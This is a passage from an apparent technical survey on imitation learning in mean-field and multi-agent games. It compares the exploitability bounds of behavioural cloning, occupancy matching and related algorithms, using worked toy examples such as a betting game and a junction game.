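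For a fixed α, however, the exponential phase is short. The value loss can't exceed H − 1, because a car can spend at most H − 1 steps in the ditch. With α = 0.01 and L = 0.5, nearly every car is in the ditch by step 15, and each extra step then adds about 1 to the loss. The ratio of 688,000 in the table is possible only for values of ε well below 1 in 7,000. In practice, exponential growth means that the tolerable error rate for a long task shrinks exponentially with the task's length.

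### A game in which exploitability grows exponentially

Exploitability stayed low in the attractor game because the wrecks hurt the deviator as much as anyone else. It would grow if a deviator could profit from them, as is possible in the following *betting game*. This game was constructed to test Theorem 3 and does not come from the literature.

A variant of the attractor game keeps the same transitions but removes the cost of being in the ditch. At every step each agent, wherever it is, may also place a bet that pays κ·xₙ, where κ is a positive constant. Agents who don't bet receive nothing. The experts steer correctly and never bet. This is an equilibrium, because xₙ = 0 among experts and a bet would pay nothing.

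Now let everyone be a copy that steers wrong with probability α and, like the experts, never bets. The copies earn 0. A deviator who bets at every step earns κ·xₙ each time, even from the ditch, so

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)=\kappa\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}x_n\approx\kappa\,\alpha\left[\frac{(1+L)^H-1}{L^2}-\frac{H}{L}\right]$$

for small α. With κ = 1, α = 0.01, L = 0.5 and 50 steps, the exploitability is 40.6. The sum that the paper mistook for the exploitability of the attractor game is the true exploitability here.

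In Theorem 3, r_max = 0 for this game because all rewards are 0 in a population of experts. A change of 0.1 in xₙ changes the payment by 0.1κ and moves the population distribution by 0.2, so the reward coupling L_r is κ/2. The theorem therefore bounds the exploitability by 2κα(1 + L)^H/L², which is about twice the true value for long horizons and small α. For example, if κ = 1, L = 0.1, H = 50 and the copy steers wrong once in 100,000 decisions, the exploitability is 0.11 and the bound is 0.23. Without coupling, the exploitability would be 0.012.

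The factor of two comes from the proof, which allows the changed population to raise the deviator's reward and lower the copies' reward at the same time. In the betting game, only the deviator's reward changes. If agents who don't bet lose κ·xₙ, the experts are still in equilibrium and L_r is still κ/2, but the exploitability doubles. As α goes to zero, the exploitability then approaches the bound with all terms kept, so that bound is the best possible when r_max = 0, including its constant.

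Exponential growth doesn't require a reward that depends on the population. The attractor game has no such reward, and neither does a game that replaces the bet with a lottery ticket, which an agent can draw instead of steering. With probability min{1, L·xₙ} the agent moves to a prize state worth 1 at every later step, and otherwise it stays where it is. All other rewards are 0, so L_r = 0 and r_max = 1. No ticket ever wins in a population of experts. When the population consists of copies, a deviator who keeps drawing has won by step n with probability 1 − pₙ, the same as the chance that the best deviator in the attractor game is in the ditch. For α = 0.01, L = 0.5 and 50 steps, the exploitability is 40.1. For small α and long horizons it is about a quarter of the bound with all terms kept, so it also grows like (1 + L)^H.

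### A fee for each bet

Experts in the betting game have no reason to bet or to refuse, and they don't care how they steer. This weakens the game as an example, because a reader might think that the exponential growth depends on their indifference.

Two changes remove it. The first is a fee c for every bet, so that a bet pays κ·xₙ − c. The second restores the cost of 1 for each step in the ditch. Among experts, a bet now loses c, and correct steering is strictly better than wrong steering at every step except the last, where the run ends before a mistake has any effect. With κ = 1, c = 0.1, α = 0.01, L = 0.5 and 50 steps, a deviator who bets only when betting is profitable gains 36.0 from betting and 0.47 from better steering, so the exploitability is still 36.4.

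The fee also means that no bet is worth placing while the share of cars in the ditch is below c/κ, so until then a deviator can gain only by steering better. In the example, the share first exceeds 0.1 at step 5, so betting adds nothing to the exploitability of runs of up to five steps. For betting to stay unprofitable in longer runs, the copy must be more accurate. Over 50 steps, betting is never profitable if the copy steers wrong less than about once in 10,600 decisions when L = 0.1, or less than about once in 8.5 billion when L = 0.5.

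Better training therefore delays the first profitable bet only slightly when the coupling is strong. When α is small, dividing it by ten adds about 24 steps if L = 0.1 and about 6 if L = 0.5. Without coupling, the share in the ditch grows like nα, so the same improvement makes the safe period about ten times as long.

### Converting an error into a loss, and learning from few recordings

The betting game shows how exploitable a population of copies can be when each copy has cloning error ε. A bound of this kind, called a *conversion bound*, takes ε as given, as Theorem 3 does. A *statistical lower bound* instead states that, with N recorded runs, every possible learner will do badly in at least one game of some class.

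The betting game doesn't provide a statistical lower bound, because it is very easy to learn. The experts are always on the road, always steer correctly and never bet, so one recorded run contains everything a learner needs to copy them. A learner who repeats the recorded actions has α = 0 and an exploitability of 0. The game only shows how much damage an error can do if a learner makes one.

For comparison, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves a statistical lower bound for two players with opposite interests. In its three-state game, one player can deviate to a state that equilibrium play seldom or never reaches. If the recordings contain nothing about that state, no learner can know how to respond there, and for any method that uses recordings alone there is a game with an expected exploitability of at least (H − 1)/60. But this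 game has two players rather than a large population, and the difficulty comes from missing recordings rather than from drift that builds up.

There appears to be no published lower bound of either type for imitation in mean-field games. Ramponi and colleagues listed finding one as an open problem in 2023. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) describes their exponential result only as an upper bound. Lambrecht and Laurière extended that result to common noise in 2026, but they also proved only upper bounds.

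*On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) provides related evidence from mean-field games in which learners explore instead of copying experts. The amount of data in its guarantee grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constants, and the paper conjectures that this reflects a fundamental difficulty when one assumes little about the game. The exponential terms disappear under the extra assumption that differences between populations shrink over time.

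The proof by Yardim and colleagues for finitely many players shows how exponential growth can arise. Their game has six states, and the population starts half on the left and half on the right. Agents tend to move to the more crowded side, and this tendency is very strong near an even split. With infinitely many players, the split stays even forever. With N players, the imbalance due to chance grows about fivefold every two steps. After on the order of log N steps, everyone is on the same side at every second step, and from then on a deviator's total gain grows linearly with the number of steps. The amplification is the same as in the betting game and leads to real exploitability, but it starts from chance rather than from copying errors.

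A variant of the betting game may lead to a statistical lower bound for cloning. It uses the hazards from the earlier single-copy example, a road with ten kinds of rare hazard, where any learner that has N recorded runs and doesn't know the transitions steers wrong about 1.8/N of the time on average. The variant adds these hazards to the road in the betting game and removes the fee and the cost of the ditch. A learner could protect itself by always betting, so there is also a second version in which each bet loses κ·xₙ. Recordings of experts look the same in both versions because experts leave no wrecks. The exploitability of the learner's policy, averaged over the two versions, is half of κ times the sum of xₙ, however often the policy bets.

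With κ = 1, L = 0.1 and 100 steps, keeping that average below 1 would take more than a million recorded runs, compared with about 4,500 without coupling. The required number would grow like (1 + L)^H for any method that learns only from recordings. This argument is a sketch, not a published theorem. A full proof would have to treat the averages over hazards carefully, and it would not cover learners that know the transitions or can observe what a population of copies does.

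## Proofs about matching where agents go instead of copying actions

Cloning compares actions only in states that the expert visits, so a low cloning error doesn't guarantee that the copy will reach the same states as the expert. A learner that can run its policy in the environment can measure how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, then compare these frequencies with those in the recordings. *Occupancy matching* means choosing the policy that makes the two sets of frequencies as close as possible. For one agent, this gives a bound on the loss that grows in proportion to H. For a population, it can replace the exponential bound on exploitability with one that grows with H², but only if the learner measures the frequencies in a population where everyone uses the learned policy.

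### The bound for one agent

As before, Gₙ is the L1 distance at step n between the state-action probabilities of the copy and those of the expert. The proof for cloning showed that Gₙ is at most (n+1)ε and then added up the steps. Suppose instead that the learner makes Gₙ itself small. Let ε_one be its largest value over the run, where the subscript stands for one copy acting alone. Each step loses at most r_max·Gₙ, so

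$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi^A)\le r_{\max}\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{one}}.$$

This bound has one fewer factor of H than the cloning bound because ε_one already includes the drift that the cloning proof had to add up. Xu and colleagues proved a version for discounted rewards, in which the loss is at most proportional to the effective horizon times the square root of a divergence between the two occupancies. They add that this does not make matching better than cloning overall.

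For a given policy, the linear matching bound can be weaker than the cloning bound. In the ditch example with no exit, an error rate of 1% over 50 steps gives a cloning error of 0.02 and an ε_one of 0.79. With r_max = 1, the cloning bound is then 25.5 and the matching bound is 39.5.

Matching helps because the learner tries to go where the expert goes rather than copy its actions. Suppose the car could leave the ditch in one step, but no recording shows how. A cloned policy may stay there for the rest of the run. A learner that matches occupancies finds that its policy spends time in the ditch while the expert spends none, so it tries other actions until one leads back to the road. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't need an expert to answer questions.

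Matching requires interaction with the environment. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a training loop in which every round starts by executing the current policy to generate new runs. A car would therefore need either a good simulator or a period of driving badly while it learns. Matching may also need more recordings. For deterministic experts and copies, Xu and colleagues' cloning bound shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs, while the corresponding term for matching shrinks like 1/√m. If we ignore constants and the complexity of the models, the cloning bound is smaller once m exceeds the square of the effective horizon, which is 10,000 pairs for γ = 0.99.

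### A contest between a reward and a policy

With many states, a learner cannot compare the frequencies one by one. Adversarial imitation avoids this by using a property of the L1 distance:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}\|\mu_n^E-\mu_n^{\pi}\|_1=\max_f\left[V_f(\pi^E)-V_f(\pi)\right].$$

Here μₙ^E and μₙ^π are the state-action probabilities of the expert and of policy π. The maximum is over all artificial rewards f(s, a, n) between −1 and 1, and V_f is the expected total of f over a run. The best f is 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the copy and −1 wherever the copy goes more often. In the ditch example, this f is 1 for correct steering on the road and −1 for everything else. The copy then scores 21.8 less than the expert, and this gap equals the sum of the 50 distances.

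Two learners train against each other. One adjusts f to separate the expert from the copy, and the other adjusts π to remove the difference. For a fixed f, training π is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward. This reward only measures the mismatch, so it need not resemble the expert's true reward.

The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy earns a higher score for pairs that look like the expert's. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, together with a term that favours random policies. Xu and colleagues show that, in practice, a simple discriminator may miss differences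 that matter for the reward, while a flexible one needs more data.

The formula suggests choosing the policy first and the reward second, but GAIL-like methods rely on the order not mattering. The order doesn't matter for one agent because the set of achievable occupancies is convex. If we toss a coin before each run to decide between two policies, we get the average of their occupancies, and some single policy produces the same average.

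### Two matching errors in a population

If the population affects only rewards, the argument for one agent carries over. The gap dₙ between the two populations is at most Gₙ, because summing over actions cannot increase an L1 distance, and the gaps fₙ are zero. The four sums from the proof for populations then give Theorem 2 of Ramponi and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le(2L_r+r_{\max})\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{one}}.$$

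If the population also affects transitions, it matters who surrounds the copy when the learner measures its occupancy. The *lone matching error* ε_one compares an expert with a single copy among experts. The *collective matching error* ε_all compares a population of experts with a population of copies:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{all}}=\max_n\|\mu_n^A-\mu_n^E\|_1.$$

A small lone error does not prevent exponential growth. The gap between the populations satisfies dₙ ≤ ε_one + fₙ(π^A), since a copy can differ from an expert through its own policy or through the changed traffic. The effect of traffic still follows fₙ₊₁ ≤ fₙ + L_P·dₙ. Together these give

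$$f_{n+1}(\pi^A)\le(1+L_P)\,f_n(\pi^A)+L_P\,\varepsilon_{\text{one}},\qquad d_n\le\varepsilon_{\text{one}}(1+L_P)^n.$$

This leads to Theorem 4:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\left[r_{\max}H+2(1+L_P)^H\,\frac{r_{\max}+L_r}{L_P}\right]\varepsilon_{\text{one}}.$$

The betting game shows that the error can indeed grow exponentially. Suppose L = 0.1 and κ = 1, and each copy steers wrong with a tiny probability p at the first of 50 steps and never again. The lone matching error is 2p. In a population of copies, debris multiplies the wrecks by about 1.1 per step, and a deviator who always bets gains about 1,057p. This gain is 529 times the lone matching error, while the factor in the theorem is 1,174.

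### Why the collective error does not compound

With the collective error, dₙ is at most ε_all at every step, by definition. The recursion for the effect of traffic becomes

$$f_{n+1}(\pi)\le f_n(\pi)+L_P\,\varepsilon_{\text{all}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_n(\pi)\le n\,L_P\,\varepsilon_{\text{all}}.$$

In the earlier proofs, a larger gap at one step allowed a larger gap at the next. Here each step adds the same fixed amount, like simple interest instead of compound interest. The remaining quantity, Gₙ, is at most ε_all + fₙ(π^A), or (1 + nL_P)ε_all. Adding everything up gives

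$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\left[(2L_r+r_{\max})H+\tfrac32L_P\,r_{\max}H(H-1)\right]\varepsilon_{\text{all}}.$$

Ramponi and colleagues round the last term up to 3L_P·r_max·H² in their Theorem 5. Unlike the bounds in Theorems 3 and 4, this bound has no division by L_P, and it reduces to the bound in Theorem 2 when L_P = 0.

The table shows how each error bounds the three quantities from the first section, for 50 steps with L_P = 0.1, r_max = 1 and L_r = 0. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the error in its row, with all terms kept.

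| Error | Loss of one copy among experts | Loss of everyone when all are copies | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning error | 1,275 | 11,189 | 21,103 |
| Lone matching error | 50 | 1,164 | 2,278 |
| Collective matching error | 173 | 50 | 418 |

The collective error ε_all bounds everyone's loss by (r_max + L_r)H·ε_all. This bound does not depend on L_P, because the error is measured on the same population whose loss it bounds. The lone error is a better guide to the loss of a single copy among experts.

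### The three errors of the same policy

A smaller factor helps only if the error is not correspondingly larger. In the attractor game with α = 0.01, L = 0.5 and 50 steps, the formulas of Ramponi and colleagues give a cloning error of 0.02, a lone matching error of about 0.79 and a collective matching error of about 2. The lone matching error is twice the 39.5% chance that a lone copy makes at least one steering mistake in 50 decisions. In a population of copies, nearly every car is in the ditch by step 20, while no expert ever is, so the collective error is close to its maximum of 2.

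With these values, Theorem 5 limits the exploitability to 7,600, although no policy in this game can have an exploitability above 49. The true value is 0.47. With weaker coupling, L = 0.1, all the bounds fall below 49 if the error rate is low enough, and the cloning bound does so at the highest error rate. With all terms kept, it falls below 49 once the copy steers wrong less than about once in 860 decisions. The bound based on the collective error requires less than about once in 17,000.

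Ramponi and colleagues plotted exploitability against each of the three errors in this game. A given policy has the same exploitability in all three plots, and the collective error looks best because it is the largest of the three errors. The plots are therefore not evidence that training on the collective error works better, although the paper concludes that matching it is always the best approach.

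In the betting game example with a single early mistake, the collective error is about 194p, and the exploitability is only 5.4 times as large. The exponential growth, a factor of about 1.1 per step, is now in the error instead of the bound. Theorem 5 therefore doesn't help with a policy that a learner has only cloned. It helps if the learner can lower ε_all during training, which requires observing what a whole population of unfinished copies does.

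### Mean-field control

The contest between reward and policy has a collective form. Suppose everyone uses π, and add up the distances between this population's state-action probabilities and the experts' over all steps. The smallest total that any policy can achieve is

$$\min_\pi\max_f\left[V_f(\pi^E,\rho^E)-V_f(\pi,\rho^{\pi})\right].$$

For a fixed f, the policy learner must maximise V_f(π, ρ^π). This is a *mean-field control* problem, in which a planner chooses one policy for everyone to maximise the average reward. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because changing π changes the population distribution ρ^π as well as each agent's behaviour.

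The difference affects which mistakes the learner tries hardest to remove, because only the planner has a reason to work on early mistakes first. Suppose L = 0.1 and there are 50 steps, and one policy steers wrong with probability p at the first step while another steers wrong with probability 50p at the last. For a single copy among experts, the distances add up to 100p under either policy. When everyone uses the policy, early mistakes leave debris for the rest of the run, so the sum is about 2,100p for the first policy but still 100p for the second.

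The method can use a planner even though the experts do not follow one, because f is an artificial reward and the planner only has to reproduce the experts' behaviour. If ε_all reaches zero, Theorem 5 guarantees that the copied policy is an equilibrium under the true reward.

Using an existing adversarial method with mean-field control as its inner problem requires choosing the reward before the policy, which exchanges the min and the max. Ramponi and colleagues assume as a heuristic that this exchange is allowed, but they do not prove it. The convexity argument for one agent fails even in the attractor game. All cars stay on the road if everyone steers correctly, and all spend the rest of the run in the ditch if everyone steers wrong at the first step. In the average of these outcomes, half the cars are in the ditch and the other half drive on undisturbed. No single policy can produce this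 average in a run of three or more steps, because the wrecked cars would leave debris that disturbs the others.

When the learner knows the experts' occupancy exactly, the two orders agree because the experts' own policy removes every difference, making both values zero. But an occupancy estimated from recordings may be one that no policy can produce, such as the half-and-half average above. If the reward is chosen first, at least one of the two extreme policies scores as well as this estimate, so the reward learner cannot find a difference. If the policy is chosen first, its occupancy always differs from the estimate, so the reward learner can find one. The two orders therefore cannot be exchanged in general for estimated occupancies, and a proof would need extra conditions on the game or the estimate.

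### What earlier methods assumed

Most earlier work on learning from populations is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to recover the experts' reward and then derives a policy from it. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) did this for social media users who move between topics. The method learned both the reward and the population's dynamics from data, and predicted the share of users on each topic better than the baselines.

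This method treats the population as a single decision-maker, so it infers the wrong reward if the experts are selfish. In the example of the two roads into town, selfish drivers split evenly, but a planner would send only a quarter of them down the narrow road, for an average of 18.75 minutes. Someone who sees the even split and believes that a planner chose it would infer that the narrow road takes 10 + 10x minutes, and so underestimate the effect of congestion by half.

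Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, identified this problem and instead assumed a Nash equilibrium. Their method estimates the experts' population distribution from recordings of individuals, holds it fixed, and looks for a reward that makes the experts' policy a best response to that distribution. In simulations with 100 agents and 50 steps, it recovered rewards more accurately than Yang and colleagues' method when agents had conflicting interests. When agents cooperated, both methods worked, but Chen and colleagues' method needed fewer recordings.

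Real experts are not perfectly rational, and a game may have several equilibria. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a bonus for randomness to the experts' objective and assumes that the resulting equilibrium is unique. The method trains a discriminator and a policy, again with the population fixed at its estimate. Its guarantee applies only as the number of recordings goes to infinity. The tests measured how well one agent does among experts when it follows the learned reward, so they provide no evidence about exploitability when every agent follows that reward.

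Zhiyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2023 for experts in a *correlated equilibrium*, where agents respond to a shared signal such as public route recommendations. According to Ramponi and colleagues, this method also fixes the population at the experts' distribution and then applies GAIL. They object that all methods of this type control something close to the lone matching error, for which the bound on exploitability is exponential. They also consider it circular to estimate the experts' distribution first and then use it to learn a policy that should reproduce it.

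Another approach, used in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024), is to find the most random policy consistent with the recordings. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025), the experts' distribution is constant over time, and the learned policy must keep it constant. The policy and the distribution then form an equilibrium, but this does not ensure that the population returns to the distribution after a small disturbance. In the attractor game, a population entirely on the road stays there under correct steering, but a few wrecks are enough to start a pile-up.

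Recovering the reward could in principle avoid compounding. If the transitions are known and the learned reward is within δ of the true one everywhere, an exact equilibrium for the learned reward has exploitability of at most 2Hδ under the true reward, regardless of L_P. Learning the reward that accurately everywhere is difficult because recordings of experts contain little information about rewards in populations that never occur among experts, such as the payment for a bet after many cars have crashed.

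### Algorithms that come close to the proposal

There appears to be no published algorithm that combines adversarial imitation with mean-field control as Ramponi and colleagues proposed in 2023. In their work on common noise, Lambrecht and Laurière extended Theorem 5 instead. If agents react to the population with sensitivity L_E, the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\left[H(2L_r+r_{\max}+3L_Er_{\max})+3r_{\max}H^2(L_P+L_E)\right]\varepsilon_{\text{all}},$$

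with ε_all averaged over the shocks. It still grows with H², but the reaction can be expensive. For 50 steps with L_P = 0.1, r_max = 1 and L_r = 0, raising L_E from 0 to 1 increases the factor from 800 to 8,450.

One of their algorithms does train a policy on the population that the policy itself produces. It adjusts a neural network until a population using it reproduces a given sequence of distributions. However, the sequence comes from an equilibrium they have already computed, and the purpose is to compress a long list of policies into one expert. The algorithm simulates the population in a known model and compares only states, so it can calculate the distance between distributions directly, without training against an adversarial reward. The imitation itself is still cloning, since the learner is placed among experts and copies their actions.

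In *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) estimate the game instead of copying a policy. They assume that the game belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters, which can affect transitions as well as rewards. They estimate these parameters from recordings of the whole population, then compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. In three simulated games, the method recovered the true parameters from a small number of partial recordings, more accurately than an adaptation of the 2022 method of Chen and colleagues. The method depends on the family containing the true game and on each game having only one equilibrium behaviour. Different parameters may also produce the same recordings. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that any parameters that fit the distribution of recordings have the same equilibria as the true game, provided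 that the transitions are known, the recordings show states and actions at every step, and one can work out the shocks from them.

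## Proofs for games with finitely many players

In a mean-field game, one agent is too small to affect the others, but in a game with only a few players it can. If one driver swerves, the driver in the next lane has to react, and may then be in a situation that no recording of expert driving contains. A cloned policy can therefore match the experts perfectly in every state they visit and still be easy to exploit.

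The standard model is a *Markov game*. All n players see the same state, each chooses an action, and the next state depends on the current state and all the players' actions. Each player receives its own reward, here between −1 and 1 per step.

### A perfect copy that a deviator can exploit

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, constructed a two-player game in which this happens. In a slightly simplified version, each player chooses A, B or C at the start. If player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A, they go to a junction. Any other pair of actions puts them on a road that gives no reward for the rest of the run. At the junction, the same pair of actions leads to a road that gives each player a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Any other pair leads to the road with no reward.

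The experts both choose A at the start, and they would both choose C at the junction. This is an equilibrium because player 2 cannot reach the junction alone, and if player 1 reaches it by switching to B, player 2 chooses C and the reward stays at zero.

The copies also choose A at the start, but at the junction they choose A instead of C. No recording contains the junction, so the cloning error is 0 and the copies' state-action frequencies equal the experts'. Player 1 can now choose B twice and earn 1 at each of the remaining H − 2 steps. With H = 50, the value loss is 0 and the exploitability is 48.

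In this game the deviation also helps player 2. In the zero-sum games below, whatever one player gains the other loses.

The mean-field bounds rule out such a case because they limit exploitability to a multiple of ε, which is 0 when ε is 0.

### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang and colleagues consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by departing from them. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' policies are independent.

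Let J_i(π) be player i's expected total reward when everyone follows the joint policy π. Let J_i(π, φ) be the same when player i alone applies a deviation φ, a rule that replaces the recommended action with another. The *value gap* is the largest loss of any player when all are obedient:

$$\max_i\left[J_i(\pi^E)-J_i(\pi^A)\right].$$

The *regret* of a policy is the most that any player could gain by deviating, and the *regret gap* is the copies' regret minus the experts':

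$$R(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\varphi}\left[J_i(\pi,\varphi)-J_i(\pi)\right],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\pi^A)-R(\pi^E).$$

If the experts are in equilibrium, their regret is zero, so the regret gap equals the exploitability of the copies. With a single player, the two gaps are equal.

A deviator's gain among copies has three parts:

$$J_i(\pi^A,\varphi)-J_i(\pi^A)=\left[J_i(\pi^A,\varphi)-J_i(\pi^E,\varphi)\right]+\left[J_i(\pi^E,\varphi)-J_i(\pi^E)\right]+\left[J_i(\pi^E)-J_i(\pi^A)\right].$$

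The middle bracket is at most the experts' regret. The last bracket is at most the value gap, which is of order εH² for cloning if ε measures the error of the joint policy. The first bracket compares a deviator among copies with the same deviator among experts. In the game with the junction, the first bracket equals 48 and the other two equal 0. The mean-field proof has a corresponding term, but the constants L_P and L_r bound it.

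Tang and colleagues bound the first bracket when the experts visit every state. Let β be the smallest share of time that the experts spend in any state. A deviation may keep the game in the state they visit least, where the copies' error can be as large as ε/β. If ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the error there can reach 0.1. The regret gap of cloning is then at most of order εuH/β, where u again bounds the loss from one wrong action if the experts' policy takes over afterwards. The gap reaches this bound in some games, and 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon.

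Matching occupancies has the same bound, with the same 1/β. For one agent, running the policy in the environment reduced the growth from H² to H. This helps much less here, because reaching the junction during training doesn't show the learner what the experts would do there.

Two algorithms remove the factor 1/β from the bound. MALICE requires recordings that cover every state and the ability to run the copies in the environment. It gives a recorded state more weight if a deviation would lead there more often than the experts go there. BLADES works without full coverage but requires an expert who can answer questions. It tries every deviation against the current copies, and the expert says what the experts would do in the states that come up.

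Both algorithms have a regret gap of order εuH, where ε is now the error under the worst deviation. This bound does not contain β, but the weights in MALICE can be as large as 1/β, so a small β can still make ε large. Both algorithms also go through every possible deviation. With 10 states and 3 actions, each player has 3³⁰ of them, or about 200 trillion.

### How many recordings cloning needs

*Learning Equilibria from Data* replaces full coverage with a weaker condition, for two players with opposite interests. Let μ be a policy of player 1 and ν a policy of player 2. Let d^{μ,ν}(s) be the discounted share of time that the game spends in state s under these policies. The *concentrability coefficient* is

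$$C(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu',\nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}+\max_{\nu'}\max_s\frac{d^{\mu^E,\nu'}(s)}{d^{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)},$$

where μ′ ranges over the best responses to ν, and ν′ over the best responses to μ. Each fraction measures how much more often a state comes up when one player deviates than when both are experts. If the experts spend 1% of the time in a state and a deviator could make that 50%, the ratio is 50. If the experts never go there and a deviator can, it is infinite.

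With probability at least 95%, the Nash gap after cloning N recorded runs is at most

$$C(\mu^A,\nu^A)\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,A\,\log^2(40S)}{N}},$$

where S is the number of states, A is the larger number of actions, and the Nash gap adds up what the two players could gain. The proof takes a best responder to the copy and compares its reward against the copy with its reward against the expert. The difference depends on the copy's errors in the states that this responder reaches while playing the expert. Recordings measure errors only in the states that two experts reach, and C is the cost of switching from one set of states to the other.

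The constants are far too large for practical use. C is at least 2, because both ratios are at least 1. Even with C = 2, 10 states, 3 actions and γ = 0.98, the bound requires about 17 billion runs to guarantee a Nash gap of 10, a tenth of the maximum. The bound is useful for showing how the number of runs required changes with C.

### A gap that knowing the transitions cannot close

In the game with the junction, a learner that knows the transitions can protect itself, because it can tell that C leads to the road with zero reward whatever player 1 does. That road appears in the recordings. *Learning Equilibria from Data* therefore constructs a harder game, in which knowing the transitions doesn't help.

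Two experts always take a safe path from the start, but either player can divert the game to a gate. At the gate, each player has one safe action out of three or more. If a player chooses any other action, the opponent has a reply that wins a point at every later step. Each pair of actions at the gate leads to a different state that no recording contains, so even a learner that knows every transition can't tell which action is safe and has to guess. Its expected Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), however many recordings it has.

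With several players, asking the expert helps. This reverses the situation for a single copy, where knowing the transitions reduced the number of recordings needed and asking the expert did not help in the worst case.

### Which coefficient is unavoidable

The coefficient C(μ^A, ν^A) depends on the copies, so nobody can know it before training. *Learning Equilibria from Data* remarks that with unlimited data the coefficient becomes C(μ^E, ν^E), which depends only on the experts. If that were always true, cloning would succeed whenever C(μ^E, ν^E) is finite.

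The three-state game in the follow-up paper by Freihaut and colleagues is a counterexample. Player 2 chooses at the start between a state worth nothing to either player and a state where they play a version of matching pennies. An expert player 1 wins 1 on average at matching pennies, so player 2 does best to avoid that state, and C(μ^E, ν^E) is finite. But the copy of player 1 was trained on no recordings of matching pennies and may play it badly, in which case player 2 gains by choosing it.

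The relevant coefficient is C_max, the largest value of C(μ, ν) over all pairs of policies. These include deviations that would do badly against an expert but may do well against a copy. In some games, any method that uses only recordings needs at least on the order of C_max/g² of them to reach a Nash gap of g. The factor C_max arises because the rare state may appear in only one run in C_max. The factor 1/g² arises because it takes on the order of 1/g² visits to that state to tell apart two versions of matching pennies whose values differ by g. Cloning needs on the order of C_max²/g² recordings, so its dependence on g is the best possible, but its dependence on C_max may not be.

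If the learner can query the expert, the bound no longer depends on C_max. MAIL-WARM, the algorithm of Freihaut and colleagues, lets an expert play one side and trains the other side to reach each state at each step in turn. It records the expert's actions during these runs and then applies ordinary behavioural cloning to the recordings, which now cover the states a deviating player could lead the game into. In a small two-player grid world, MAIL-WARM's exploitability fell as the data grew, while that of ordinary cloning stayed the same.

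The table compares it with MALICE, BLADES and two earlier algorithms from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL. MAIL-BRO trains against best responses to the current copies. MURMAIL replaces those best responses with policies chosen to reach the states where copy and expert differ most. When rewards are discounted, H is the effective horizon. The table omits constants and logarithms.

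| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of g |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings, finite C_max | H⁴SA·C_max²/g² |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state, runs in the environment | No known bound |
| BLADES | Answers from the expert | No known bound |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers from the expert, a way to compute best responses | H⁴SA²/g⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Answers from the expert | H¹²S⁴A⁵/g⁸ |
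| MAIL-WARM | Answers from the expert | H⁷S³A³/g² |

### When exact matching is enough

Bergerault and colleagues ask what a learner can conclude from a given imitation error, regardless of the number of recordings. They first consider an error of zero, where the copies match the experts' state-action frequencies exactly. If the experts visit every state, the copies must have the same policies as the experts, because dividing the frequency of each state-action pair by the frequency of the state gives the policy. The Nash gap is therefore 0.

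Both conditions are necessary. The game with the junction shows this for full coverage. A game with three states shows that matching only the states is not enough. Its experts always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. A pair of copies that always choose different actions from each other also visits the three states equally often, but earns −1 per step. Player 2 could gain at least 5/3 per step by switching to the experts' action.

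Full coverage also gives little protection when the matching is only approximate. In a game based on one of theirs, player 1 can reach the same final state by a long route or a shortcut. Player 2's expert action in that state makes player 1 lose a point per step, so an expert player 1 takes the long route to delay the loss. If the long route takes 300 steps and γ = 0.98, the final state accounts for only 0.2% of the experts' discounted time. Suppose the copy of player 2 always chooses a wrong action there that gives player 1 a point per step instead. Its cloning error is still below 0.005, but player 1 can gain about 49, almost half the maximum, by deviating to the shortcut.

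Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the whole game is known. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in general.

### Dominant strategies and continuous best responses

An expert's policy is a *dominant strategy* if it is a best response whatever the others do. If all the experts have dominant strategies, cloning has a guarantee that needs no coverage at all. The best deviation from the copies is then to play the expert's policy, so player i's largest gain is

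$$\left[J_i(\pi_i^E,\pi_{-i}^A)-J_i(\pi^E)\right]+\left[J_i(\pi^E)-J_i(\pi^A)\right],$$

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i.

Both brackets compare a joint policy with the experts' joint policy, so the L1 proof for one copy applies to each. If every player has a cloning error of at most ε, the L1 distance between the joint policies is at most (n − 1)ε in the first bracket and nε in the second. The Nash gap, here the largest gain of any one player, is therefore at most

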